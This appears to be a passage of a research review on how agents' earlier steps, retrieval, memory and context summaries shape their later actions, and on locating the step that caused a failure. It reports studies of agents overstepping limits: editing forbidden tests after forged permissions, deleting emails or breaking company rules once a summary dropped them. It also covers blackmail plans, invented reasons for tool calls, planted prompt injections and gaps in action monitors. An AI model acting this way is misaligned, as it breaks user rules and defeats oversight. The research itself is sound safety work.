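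*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a related objection to hint tests, arguing that reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that went into a model's computation. This is a fair objection to treating the acknowledgement rate as a general score for faithfulness, but it is less persuasive when the omitted hint decided the answer, as it often did in these tests.

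Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning is useful for monitoring and object mainly to its use as an explanation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning as a true account of what the model computed, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know if the model relied on the scan or on something irrelevant in the patient's file, and can't tell which from a plausible argument for the diagnosis.

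METR's argument works well for the blackmail scenario, because the model writes out its plan before sending the threat, so a monitor can stop the email. The argument is less useful for judging intent, because the stated motive may not be what drives the action. Likewise, Qwen3-4B invented reasons for tool calls that researchers had steered it towards.

The argument is weaker for influences that need no written reasoning. METR itself expects that a model could take an applicant's race or gender into account, flatter a user, or behave slightly differently during a test without leaving any sign in its chain of thought. This category grows as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

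An operator can test for such suspected influences directly. To find out whether the order of the supplier list decides the purchase, the operator can rerun the agent many times with the list shuffled and count its purchases from each supplier, whatever reasons it gives.

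## Choices made in earlier steps of the run

Shuffling the supplier list can show that its order influences the purchase, but not at which step the influence took effect. By the time the purchasing agent buys a chair at step 9, earlier steps have narrowed its options. At step 3 it opened only Northgate's catalogue. From then on it was comparing only Northgate's four chairs, so it could not find a cheaper one from another supplier, however carefully it weighed price and delivery.

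A plan can narrow the choice further. The plan at step 4 named the £180 chair, and in steps 5 to 8 the agent only checked whether it could buy that chair. Poorly specified plans may also do more damage than having no plan, as they did in a study of 10,000 runs that Huo and colleagues cite.

Assumptions may persist partly because the agent reads them back as its own words. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning on mathematics and logic problems and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the purchasing agent assumed at step 2 that the list ranked the suppliers by preference, it might likewise have questioned that assumption had someone else suggested it.

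An agent also changes files, and its later work starts from whatever it left behind. In *ChainSWE* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), agents had to fix chains of real software bugs one after another in the same repository. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the repository to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work. The inherited files accounted for 48% of the failures on later bugs. Giving agents the history of their earlier fixes helped only slightly. A small portion of the failures were unavoidable, because the later tests depended on requirements that no agent could have inferred from the earlier bug descriptions.

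### The decisive step

Researchers who study failure attribution try to find the step that made a run fail. They usually look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it through a hypothetical rerun. Keep everything before step t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the system continue. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the decisive step is the earliest of these:

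t* = min {t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed}

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires the original step to be a mistake, which matters in the chair example. Opening Northgate's catalogue first was not a mistake, since the agent had to start with some supplier. The first mistake was planning the order at step 4 without opening a second catalogue, so step 4 is the decisive step. But in the invented probabilities, the largest shift was at step 3, because an agent that had seen a suitable chair was very likely to make that mistake.

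The definition also treats the effect of a correction as certain. In the same invented figures, an agent rerun without a correction avoids the unchecked Northgate order 60% of the time, so one successful rerun with a correction would be weak evidence that the correction worked.

### Finding the decisive step in a transcript

In most attribution methods, a model reads the finished transcript and names a step as the cause of the failure, without rerunning anything. Researchers then compare its answer with a label. The benchmark Who&When (2025) contains 184 labelled failures by teams of agents built on GPT-4o. In 126 of these runs, software assembled a team for the task, and in the other 58 the team had a fixed, hand-built design. Shah reports that the best method at the time found the exact step in about 14% of cases.

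One difficulty is that later steps often look worse than the mistake that led to them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover, and a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore pass some of the blame back to earlier steps:

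new score of step i = own score + γ × average score of later steps, weighted by how much each draws on step i

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much blame moves back to earlier steps. The scores come from the activations of a model that reads the transcript. The weights come from that model's attention, which measures how strongly it draws on earlier text while processing later text.

Deng and colleagues have a model map which steps used the results of which others before it picks the step at fault. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer that five films appeared in both. The correct answer was six, because the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place. Using the map, the model picked step 16, which was also the step labelled as the error.

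To get its labels, *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead replayed the opening of successful runs exactly, injected one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step of the error. In cells with two figures, the first is for the automatically assembled teams and the second is for the hand-built one.

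| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|
| One reading by a model, tested by Jin and colleagues | 22–27% / 3–18% | 21–33% |
| Trained encoder, Jin and colleagues | 45.4% / 33.3% | 91.4% |
| One reading by a model, tested by Deng and colleagues | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Map of dependencies, Deng and colleagues | 49–53% | 76–80% |
| Blame passed back, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% / 34.5% | Not reported |

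The high scores on Who&When Pro call for caution. Its text runs average only 5.9 steps, and random guessing found the right step 25.7% of the time. Jin and colleagues trained their encoder on 5,006 runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned to recognize injected errors. The scores for a single reading also differ greatly between the two tests, probably because the teams used different models and selections of runs.

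Who&When is the better guide to failures that arise naturally, and even the best methods miss the exact step on it about half the time. Their answers are often close, but one plain reading, a much simpler method, comes close almost as often. With the model GLM-5.2, the map of dependencies led to an answer within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the plain reading. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing better among neighbouring steps.

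Jin and colleagues also tested whether a decisive step stands out in a model's raw activations. They had Qwen3.5-27B read the failed runs and averaged its last-layer activations over each step. The decisive step's similarity to the step before it was 0.77 for the hand-built team and 0.90 for the assembled teams, where 1 means the two averages point in the same direction. They then scored how well decisive steps from different runs separated from all other steps, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for overlapping groups. The scores were 0.05 for the hand-built team and −0.04 for the assembled teams.

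The trained encoder raised these separation scores to 0.59 and 0.29, so the activations contained useful information that a simple comparison could not detect. The activations came from a model reading a transcript it had not produced, so the result does not show whether an agent's own activations change at the moment it makes a mistake.

### Causes and coincidences

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. For example, one widely used list of failure types includes poor verification, but its creators reported that poor verification is also common in successful runs.

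Pakhomov and Nijkamp use a set of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contained planted instructions, to show how a label can mislead. Of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, 84.9% had received the instruction through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the instruction that way, so the high share doesn't show that agents trust services too much. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.63 to 2.02).

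They propose that anyone who blames something in an agent's history, such as the summary that dropped the two-supplier rule, should test the claim by replaying the run with only that thing changed.

### Causal Agent Replay, step by step

Shah's method, *Causal Agent Replay*, carries out reruns of this kind to find the step responsible for an outcome. Applied to the chairs, its basic procedure would be:

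1. Record the run, including the exact context before each action, and score the outcome as 1 for an unchecked Northgate order and 0 for anything else.
2. Choose a step. Keep every action before it and have the same model choose again from the same context.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times from the same step.
4. Compare the average score with the original run's score of 1, and compute a confidence interval for the difference.
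5. Do the same for the other steps.

With the invented probabilities from earlier, the results would be:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in an unchecked Northgate order | Reduction from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (budget check) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 (catalogue search) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 4 (plan) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 (stock check) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 9 (purchase) | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The budget check had almost no influence on the choice of supplier, but it appears to matter most because every rerun from step 1 also repeats the catalogue search.

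Shah's rule of picking the latest step with a measurable effect works well in Shah's own example, where a customer plants an instruction to issue a refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the steps after the decision rarely changes anything, so the rule picks the decision rather than the refund itself.

The rule works less well for the chairs. With enough reruns, it selects the purchase, although most of the risk had built up much earlier. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table identifies the search instead.

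Shah tested the method only on small artificial models of a run, where the causes were known in advance. In one model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The version of the method that divides credit between steps assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero, which is close to the correct answer. Real agents' runs are longer, and the causes of their outcomes aren't known in advance.

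### Where coding agents lose their chance of success

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared neighbouring steps in real runs. They had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software tasks eight times each, and took failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. For 47 of these runs, they restored the files at many points and let the agent continue from each one repeatedly, an average of 331 times per run. They then looked for the step where the chance of success dropped most.

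In the median run, this drop came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The step where it came was usually a read, but reads were nearly as common among the other steps. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5. At step 6 it decided that the bug was in a different class and searched for that class. The search was harmless, but none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded.

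Most failures had no such clear turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single drop made up half of the loss. A method that has to name one step will often give a somewhat arbitrary answer for these runs.

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in each transcript. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success dropped most. The researchers measured that chance just before and after 95 of the steps the models had chosen, and found no drop at 64 of them. They could have missed small drops, since they used as few as 16 continuations on each side. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 chosen steps that were measured. The two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

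These results do not show that the labels were wrong. A mistake that the agent makes nearly every time causes little or no drop, as with the plan at step 4, but correcting it could still save the run. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. Inserting a correct diagnosis there might have led to a fix, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

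Their measurements are more useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed raised the estimated success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step chosen by one of the models lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. In a check with 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. But running hundreds of continuations per run takes too much computation for routine monitoring.

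Monitors of actions could miss the early drops. Claude Code's monitor, for example, never receives file reads, so it would not see most of the steps where these agents went wrong. However, these were failed repairs, not misconduct, and harmful actions may develop differently.

### Whether a restored run matches the original

All these reruns depend on accurately restoring the agent's environment, and identical files do not guarantee this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored snapshots of a test environment at 24 points. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so the script could not introduce differences. The environment made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%.

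Each restored snapshot was identical to the original, but the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshots had not saved the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed, so the restored runs drew different numbers. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

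Two common checks would have missed the problem. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade never changed because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A model might have given up or tried another tool, but the experiment did not test this.

Some kinds of replay remain valid when the random numbers differ. Shah and Shen and colleagues average over many continuations, so their restored runs need the same range of outcomes as the original but can follow a different sequence of events. An exact match matters when someone compares a single rerun with the original and attributes every difference to the change they made. An exact match may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent the same requests again to one such model with the same random seed, and none of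 the four outputs they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched.

Shen and colleagues checked their restorations by repeating the recorded commands and comparing the output and files at each step. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and discarded the rest, mostly because commands printed values that change every time, such as random tokens.

### When a forbidden action becomes an option

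An early message can also determine whether an agent considers a forbidden action. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with seven software-repair tasks. Each contained a real bug and a test that no correct fix could pass, and the instructions prohibited modifying the tests. Zhang varied the first message. One version reported that another agent had changed the test without being penalised, and another reported that such a change had been blocked. Another version contained a forged permission to change the test.

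Zhang recorded separately whether the agent seriously considered making the edit and whether it did so. GPT-5.6 Sol did neither when it learned that another agent had changed the test. The forged permission had more effect. When Sol had to submit each change as a formal patch, it considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. With a command line and a text editor, it considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two.

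Claude Fable 5.1 never considered or made the edit in any version, and it reported the conflict to a person every time under Zhang's own instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the edit once, after a forged permission, and reversed it on the next turn, so a check of the final files would have found nothing.

In Sol's two violations, the edit was the visible offence, but it resulted from Sol's earlier choice to accept the permission. A monitor of actions would also have missed the three runs in which Sol considered the edit and decided against it, although those runs show how close Sol came to making it.

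The evidence that the tools had an effect is weak. With seven runs in each condition, a difference as large as one against five would arise by chance about one time in ten. The command line also gave Sol abilities beyond an easier way to edit. Every version of the first message mentioned changing the test as an out-of-scope option, so the experiment shows how agents respond when someone points out a forbidden option, not how they come up with one themselves.

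## Choices fixed by what the agent retrieves and remembers

When the purchasing agent searched Northgate's catalogue at step 3, the search software returned four chairs. Northgate may sell forty, but the agent could compare only those four. Agents get much of what they read from searches and saved memories, so other software or an earlier session may already have narrowed their options.

### Who chooses at each stage of a search

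A search involves up to three choices: how to word the query, how to rank the results and which results to open. If the agent can save information for later sessions, it then chooses what to save.

| Choice | Who or what makes it | Passed-over alternatives in an ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query | The agent's model | None, because the log holds only the query that the agent sent |
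| Ranking of the results | The search system, under its operator's rules | None below the cut-off for what the agent receives |
| Which results to open | The agent's model | The unopened titles, if the log keeps tool results |
| What to save for later sessions | The agent's model or the harness | The unsaved text, if someone keeps the earlier session's log |

The wording of a query often depends on what the agent has just read. In *Bridge Evidence*, a Qwen2.5-7B agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search found a passage that didn't mention a party but identified the governor as Linda Lingle, so the agent could then search for her party. *Bridge Evidence* deleted documents one at a time from runs on 1,000 questions and compared the answers, the next queries and the number of turns. In 35.7% of 23,322 cases, the deleted document had helped the run, even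 though a model given only that document and the question answered no better than with no document. Some of these cases may be chance, since deleting any document changes the context slightly. But a reviewer who checks only whether each document contains the answer would overlook passages like the one about Lingle.

The log of a single run can't show that another run of the same agent might have searched for something else. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In 50.5% of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's runs first took different actions at step 2, when the agent had received only one tool result. The figure was 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

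The ranking can also influence which of the visible results the agent chooses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.1% of the time when it was eighth on the list, and about seven times as often when it was first. The effect differed between models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When price was the only information and both products cost the same, every model took the first one almost every time. The price difference needed to overcome this preference depended on how sensitive the model was to price. If Northgate had paid a marketplace for first place, the purchasing agent's log could show the order of the results but probably not the payment.

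The search tool determines whether the agent chooses which results to open. In Mehta's experiment, a search returned only titles, and the agent had to call a second tool to read a document. A full log of the run shows which titles the agent ignored. The search system in *Bridge Evidence* ranked 50 passages and put the text of the top ten into the agent's context, so the agent had no results to open and never saw the other 40.

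### Repeated runs that read the same text

An agent may behave similarly across several runs only because it read the same documents each time. Mehta and Datta (2026) encountered this problem in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, when they tried to detect from activations whether an agent had settled on a course. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, half easy and half hard. The agent could search, retrieve a document or finish.

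At step 4, they took the activations h at the last token the model had written and compared them between runs of the same question:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta then measured how much the length of the runs varied:

variability = standard deviation of the number of steps ÷ average number of steps

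Questions with more similar activations had steadier runs. The correlation was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. It was absent at the first two steps. But the overlap in the text that the runs had read during the first three steps predicted variability better:

| What the runs had in common | Correlation with variability |
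|---|---|
| Search queries | −0.24 |
| Activations at step 4 | −0.35 |
| Documents retrieved | −0.40 |
| Text read | −0.63 |

When Mehta and Datta adjusted for the overlap in text, the correlation between activations and variability disappeared (it was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero). The simplest explanation is that runs with similar inputs have similar activations and then behave similarly.

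However, the adjustment doesn't rule out an early choice by the model. A model that already favors one interpretation may send similar queries in every run and therefore read similar text. Adjusting for the text would then hide the model's contribution. Mehta and Datta propose testing this by holding the retrieved documents fixed while the reasoning varies.

One experiment kept the earlier context the same and added, after step 3, either an instruction to commit to a strategy or neutral filler of the same length. Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction than with the filler. They varied only 15% less than the ordinary agent's, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy did not improve. The filler also made activations more similar than in the ordinary agent without making the runs steadier, so similar activations alone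 are weak evidence that an agent has settled.

The original correlation also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium, and in Llama on a second benchmark. In the first experiment, it was −0.57 on the easy questions but almost zero (−0.02) on the hard ones. A monitor that compared three partial runs predicted which questions would have steady runs, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it predicts only steadiness. Despite the paper's title, Mehta and Datta never observed an agent settling too early and then rejecting evidence that should have changed its course.

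### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

The similarity of activations did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of those 21 answers may have been right, because the matching rule behind the model's 70% overall accuracy could count an answer as wrong for slightly different wording. In the later experiment, the ordinary agent scored 92% under a more lenient rule. It could not have done so if it had consistently failed 21 of the 100 questions.

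Mehta's earlier study, which checked for this problem, provides better evidence. Among the consistent answers scored as wrong on the hardest questions, about 30% were right but worded differently, and the rest were real errors. Depending on the model, 5.5–10% of all tasks had a wrong majority answer even though the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. These tasks made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama's.

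Taking the majority answer from three runs therefore raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy more, to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. If ten runs of the purchasing agent all choose Northgate, it may be the best supplier, or the same search results may have misled every run.

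### Replacing remembered events

Researchers can test the influence of memory more directly by changing only what the agent remembers. Liu, Li and colleagues did this in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where pairs of agents played a trust game for up to 500 rounds. In each round, each agent earned 10 points if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. Each agent could see the last 80 rounds, and with that much history most models rarely cooperated.

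Liu and colleagues then replaced the oldest 78 of those rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The history stayed 80 rounds long, so its length could not explain the change:

| Model | Cooperation with the real history | Cooperation with 78 rounds replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% |
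| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% |

With only 40 rounds replaced, Llama-4-Scout's rate was 11.6%. The invented records clearly changed the agents' behavior, but feedback between the players may explain part of the gain. Once the altered history led one agent to cooperate, the other saw real cooperation in the two most recent rounds and had more reason to cooperate too.

Written reasoning also appeared to affect cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it had to choose without reasoning, even with 80 rounds visible. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of a bad history, but the agents that did not reason had cooperated from the start, so they had no bad history to read. A fairer test would give both versions the same record of betrayals.

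### Changing the apparent source of a claim

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, found that models corrected a wrong claim more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. The researchers inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions, the claim also appeared a second time, attributed to a different source.

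Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it pointed out 86.7% of them when they also appeared as memory entries. Repetition doesn't explain this increase, because repeating the claim inside the reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points in a control test. Each setting had just 30 tasks, which the researchers chose because the model failed to correct the error unprompted, so the figures don't show how often agents overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

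The experiment also measured whether the model named the error, but this matters less for an agent's actions than whether the model relied on the error. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, and changing the step's apparent source made no significant difference to final answers. An explicit correction would help a monitor that reads the reasoning, but the purchasing agent might order the same chair with or without it.

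Models normally did not adopt wrong claims in memory. Qwen2.5-72B adopted them in 3.3% of cases, but one sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate to 70%. A harness that introduces saved notes as established facts could have a similar effect.

### Errors that enter memory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, put a false statement into an assistant's third response and followed it through 12 further turns of conversation. The error could spread if the assistant saved it to memory or if the user, played by another model, based the next question on it. The researchers compared conversations in which the error spread by one route, both or neither.

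With both routes open, the error appeared in Qwen2.5-7B's next responses 58 percentage points more often than in the error-free conversations. After 12 turns, the difference was only 4 points. But the error could remain in memory after it disappeared from the conversation, and a direct question about the fact could bring it back. Someone reading only the recent responses might wrongly conclude that the error was gone.

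The researchers also tested corrections made before the third turn after the error. Correcting the conversation reduced the error's later effect on answers to direct questions by 27.5%, correcting the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. The study included only cases in which the false statement had entered memory, so it doesn't show how often that happens. It also measured answers rather than actions, and an agent might check a remembered fact before acting on it.

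How long an error lasted depended on the memory's design. In the main design, a model rewrote a single running memory after every turn, and errors gradually dropped out. In the alternative, the system stored every exchange separately and retrieved the three that shared the most words with the current question. Errors stayed in storage, and the retrieval rule determined whether they affected a response.

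Suppose the purchasing agent saves the note "Northgate is the preferred supplier" after this order. Next month, it may go straight to Northgate's catalogue, and the log of that session will contain the note but not the single search behind it. Deleting the note and rerunning the second session would show whether the note affected the agent's choice. An investigator would need the log of the first session to find out why the agent wrote the note.

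### Counting attacks by how they arrived

Counting successful attacks is a poor way to judge which sources of planted instructions are dangerous, because some sources are used in more attacks than others. *ActBench* (2026) tests whether office agents stay within the permissions that a harmless task requires when instructions are planted in sources such as files, web content and saved memory. In the *ActBench* runs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reanalysed, most successful attacks arrived through online services, but so did most attacks overall.

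Comparing success rates per attack would be better than comparing raw counts, but these data could not support that either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find where the agent first encountered the planted text in 97% of the runs that used services, but in only 69% of those that used local sources, such as files and saved memory. Among the runs where they could find it, attacks succeeded in 58.5% of the service runs and 65.8% of the local ones. This is the reverse of the order the raw count suggests, but the missing runs may have had different success rates.

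The tasks also differed, and without any attack, agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones. Statistical adjustment could correct little of this difference, because only one method of attack used both routes, with 195 tasks for services and 12 for local sources. To learn whether the purchasing agent trusts supplier websites too much, an operator would have to place the same false claim on a website and in a local file, keep the task the same, and compare how often the agent acts on the claim.

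## When a summary of the history removes the rule that governed the action

A saved note can carry a mistake into a later session. Within one session, the summary that replaces a long history can leave out something the agent still needs. In the purchasing run, the summary made between steps 8 and 9 left out the instruction to compare two suppliers.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. It works in four steps:

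1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a limit. Many harnesses set the limit at 90–95% of what the model can take in.
2. When the context reaches the limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far. This is usually the same model that is doing the task.
3. The harness starts a new context with the system message (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. The model no longer sees the rest of the history.
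4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises that too, including the previous summary.

The summarization prompt in these experiments asks for completed work, current work, files, next steps, technical decisions and any user constraints that should persist. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two other prompts. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help to continue the task, such as its state, next steps and lessons learned, but does not mention constraints. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a prompt with a separate section for constraints and preferences.

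A summary can omit a rule even when the summarization prompt asks the model to include it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though it may then break them. If a summary omits some of the agent's progress, the agent can often recover it by rereading its own files. But a rule from the user's first message usually isn't recorded anywhere else, so later summaries can't restore it.

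### How many rules survive

Salle and colleagues measured how many rules an agent's summaries omit using ProgramBench, in which the agent rebuilds a program from a working copy and its documentation. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, because GPT-5.3-Codex summarized its context most often and omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

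Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given Claude Code 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 19% of them. They left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The two-supplier rule is an instruction about how to work.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses when they inserted a single rule at the start of long conversations, many of which they had stitched together from separate ones. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. In one set of conversations, about 90% of rules survived at a length of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000. The share that survives therefore depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the length of the history.

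Newer models also lose information they need for the task itself. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted the context partway through runs that had succeeded and tested whether models could still finish. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 68.5%, and the average for twelve models was 56.7%.

Developers have begun to train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries and perform the task together, and their method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model. But as *RECAP* (2026) points out, a reward for finishing the task provides little information about the quality of any single summary. Such a reward would also give a model little reason to preserve a rule that it can break and still succeed.

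### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In one task, the rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does some routine work, the harness compacts the history, and a user asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. A program then checks the recipient. Five of the nine tasks had organisation-specific rules like this one, and four had common safety rules, such as not deleting a production database.

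Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models under seven conditions, including attacks and a defence, or 189 episodes per condition. No model broke a rule with the full history in the context. After one compaction of that history into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

The violations occurred when the summary omitted the rule. Five of the models committed none in the 90 episodes where the rule survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these episodes involved an attacker tampering with the context, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same result (0% and 40%).

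Wang and colleagues found a similar rate in an experiment prompted by a real incident. An OpenClaw agent had reportedly deleted a Meta employee's emails despite an instruction to confirm first. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

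An agent that loses a rule falls back on what it would do by default, which doesn't always break the rule. In Chen's tasks, models broke the rules in 47% of episodes when nobody had stated them. Default behaviour also explains why compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organisation-specific rules but by only 6 for common safety rules. Even without a stated rule, a model may refuse to delete a production database, but it can't guess that a company requires approval for purchases above $100.

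A long context can also weaken a model's attention to a rule, so Chen tested GLM-5.1 to separate that effect from the effect of omitting the rule. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when it had a summary that omitted the rule, and in 0% when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

### The summariser and the agent

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 episodes in each cell.

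| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The average violation rate ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. GLM looked safe with its own summaries but broke the rule in about half the episodes with other models' summaries. The agent also mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Still, an operator who tested only the agent's model would learn little about how safely it works after compaction.

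The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. In tests with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, because the harness kept that message intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user, by 45 when it was in a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. An operator can put rules in the system message in advance, but the office manager gave the two-supplier rule as part of the request.

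Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%, so a harness that allows longer summaries may lose fewer rules. But repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The effect also appeared with an existing summariser from LangMem, a library for agent memory, where DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM in 70%.

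### A missing rule and an available action

An agent without the rule also needs an opportunity to break it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied three things in simulated workplaces: whether the task was urgent, whether the rules remained in the agent's context, and whether a forbidden action was available. They ran five models on 16 kinds of task, for a total of 1,800 runs. A permitted way to proceed was always available. The first 1,200 runs covered six of the tasks:

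| Rules in the context | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The comparison between 9% and 55% is more informative. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the action was available.

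Ying and colleagues then tested ten new tasks in which the work was urgent, the rules were missing from the context and a forbidden action was available. They found violations in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% for Hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. When they repeated the runs with the original rules in the context, they found no violations.

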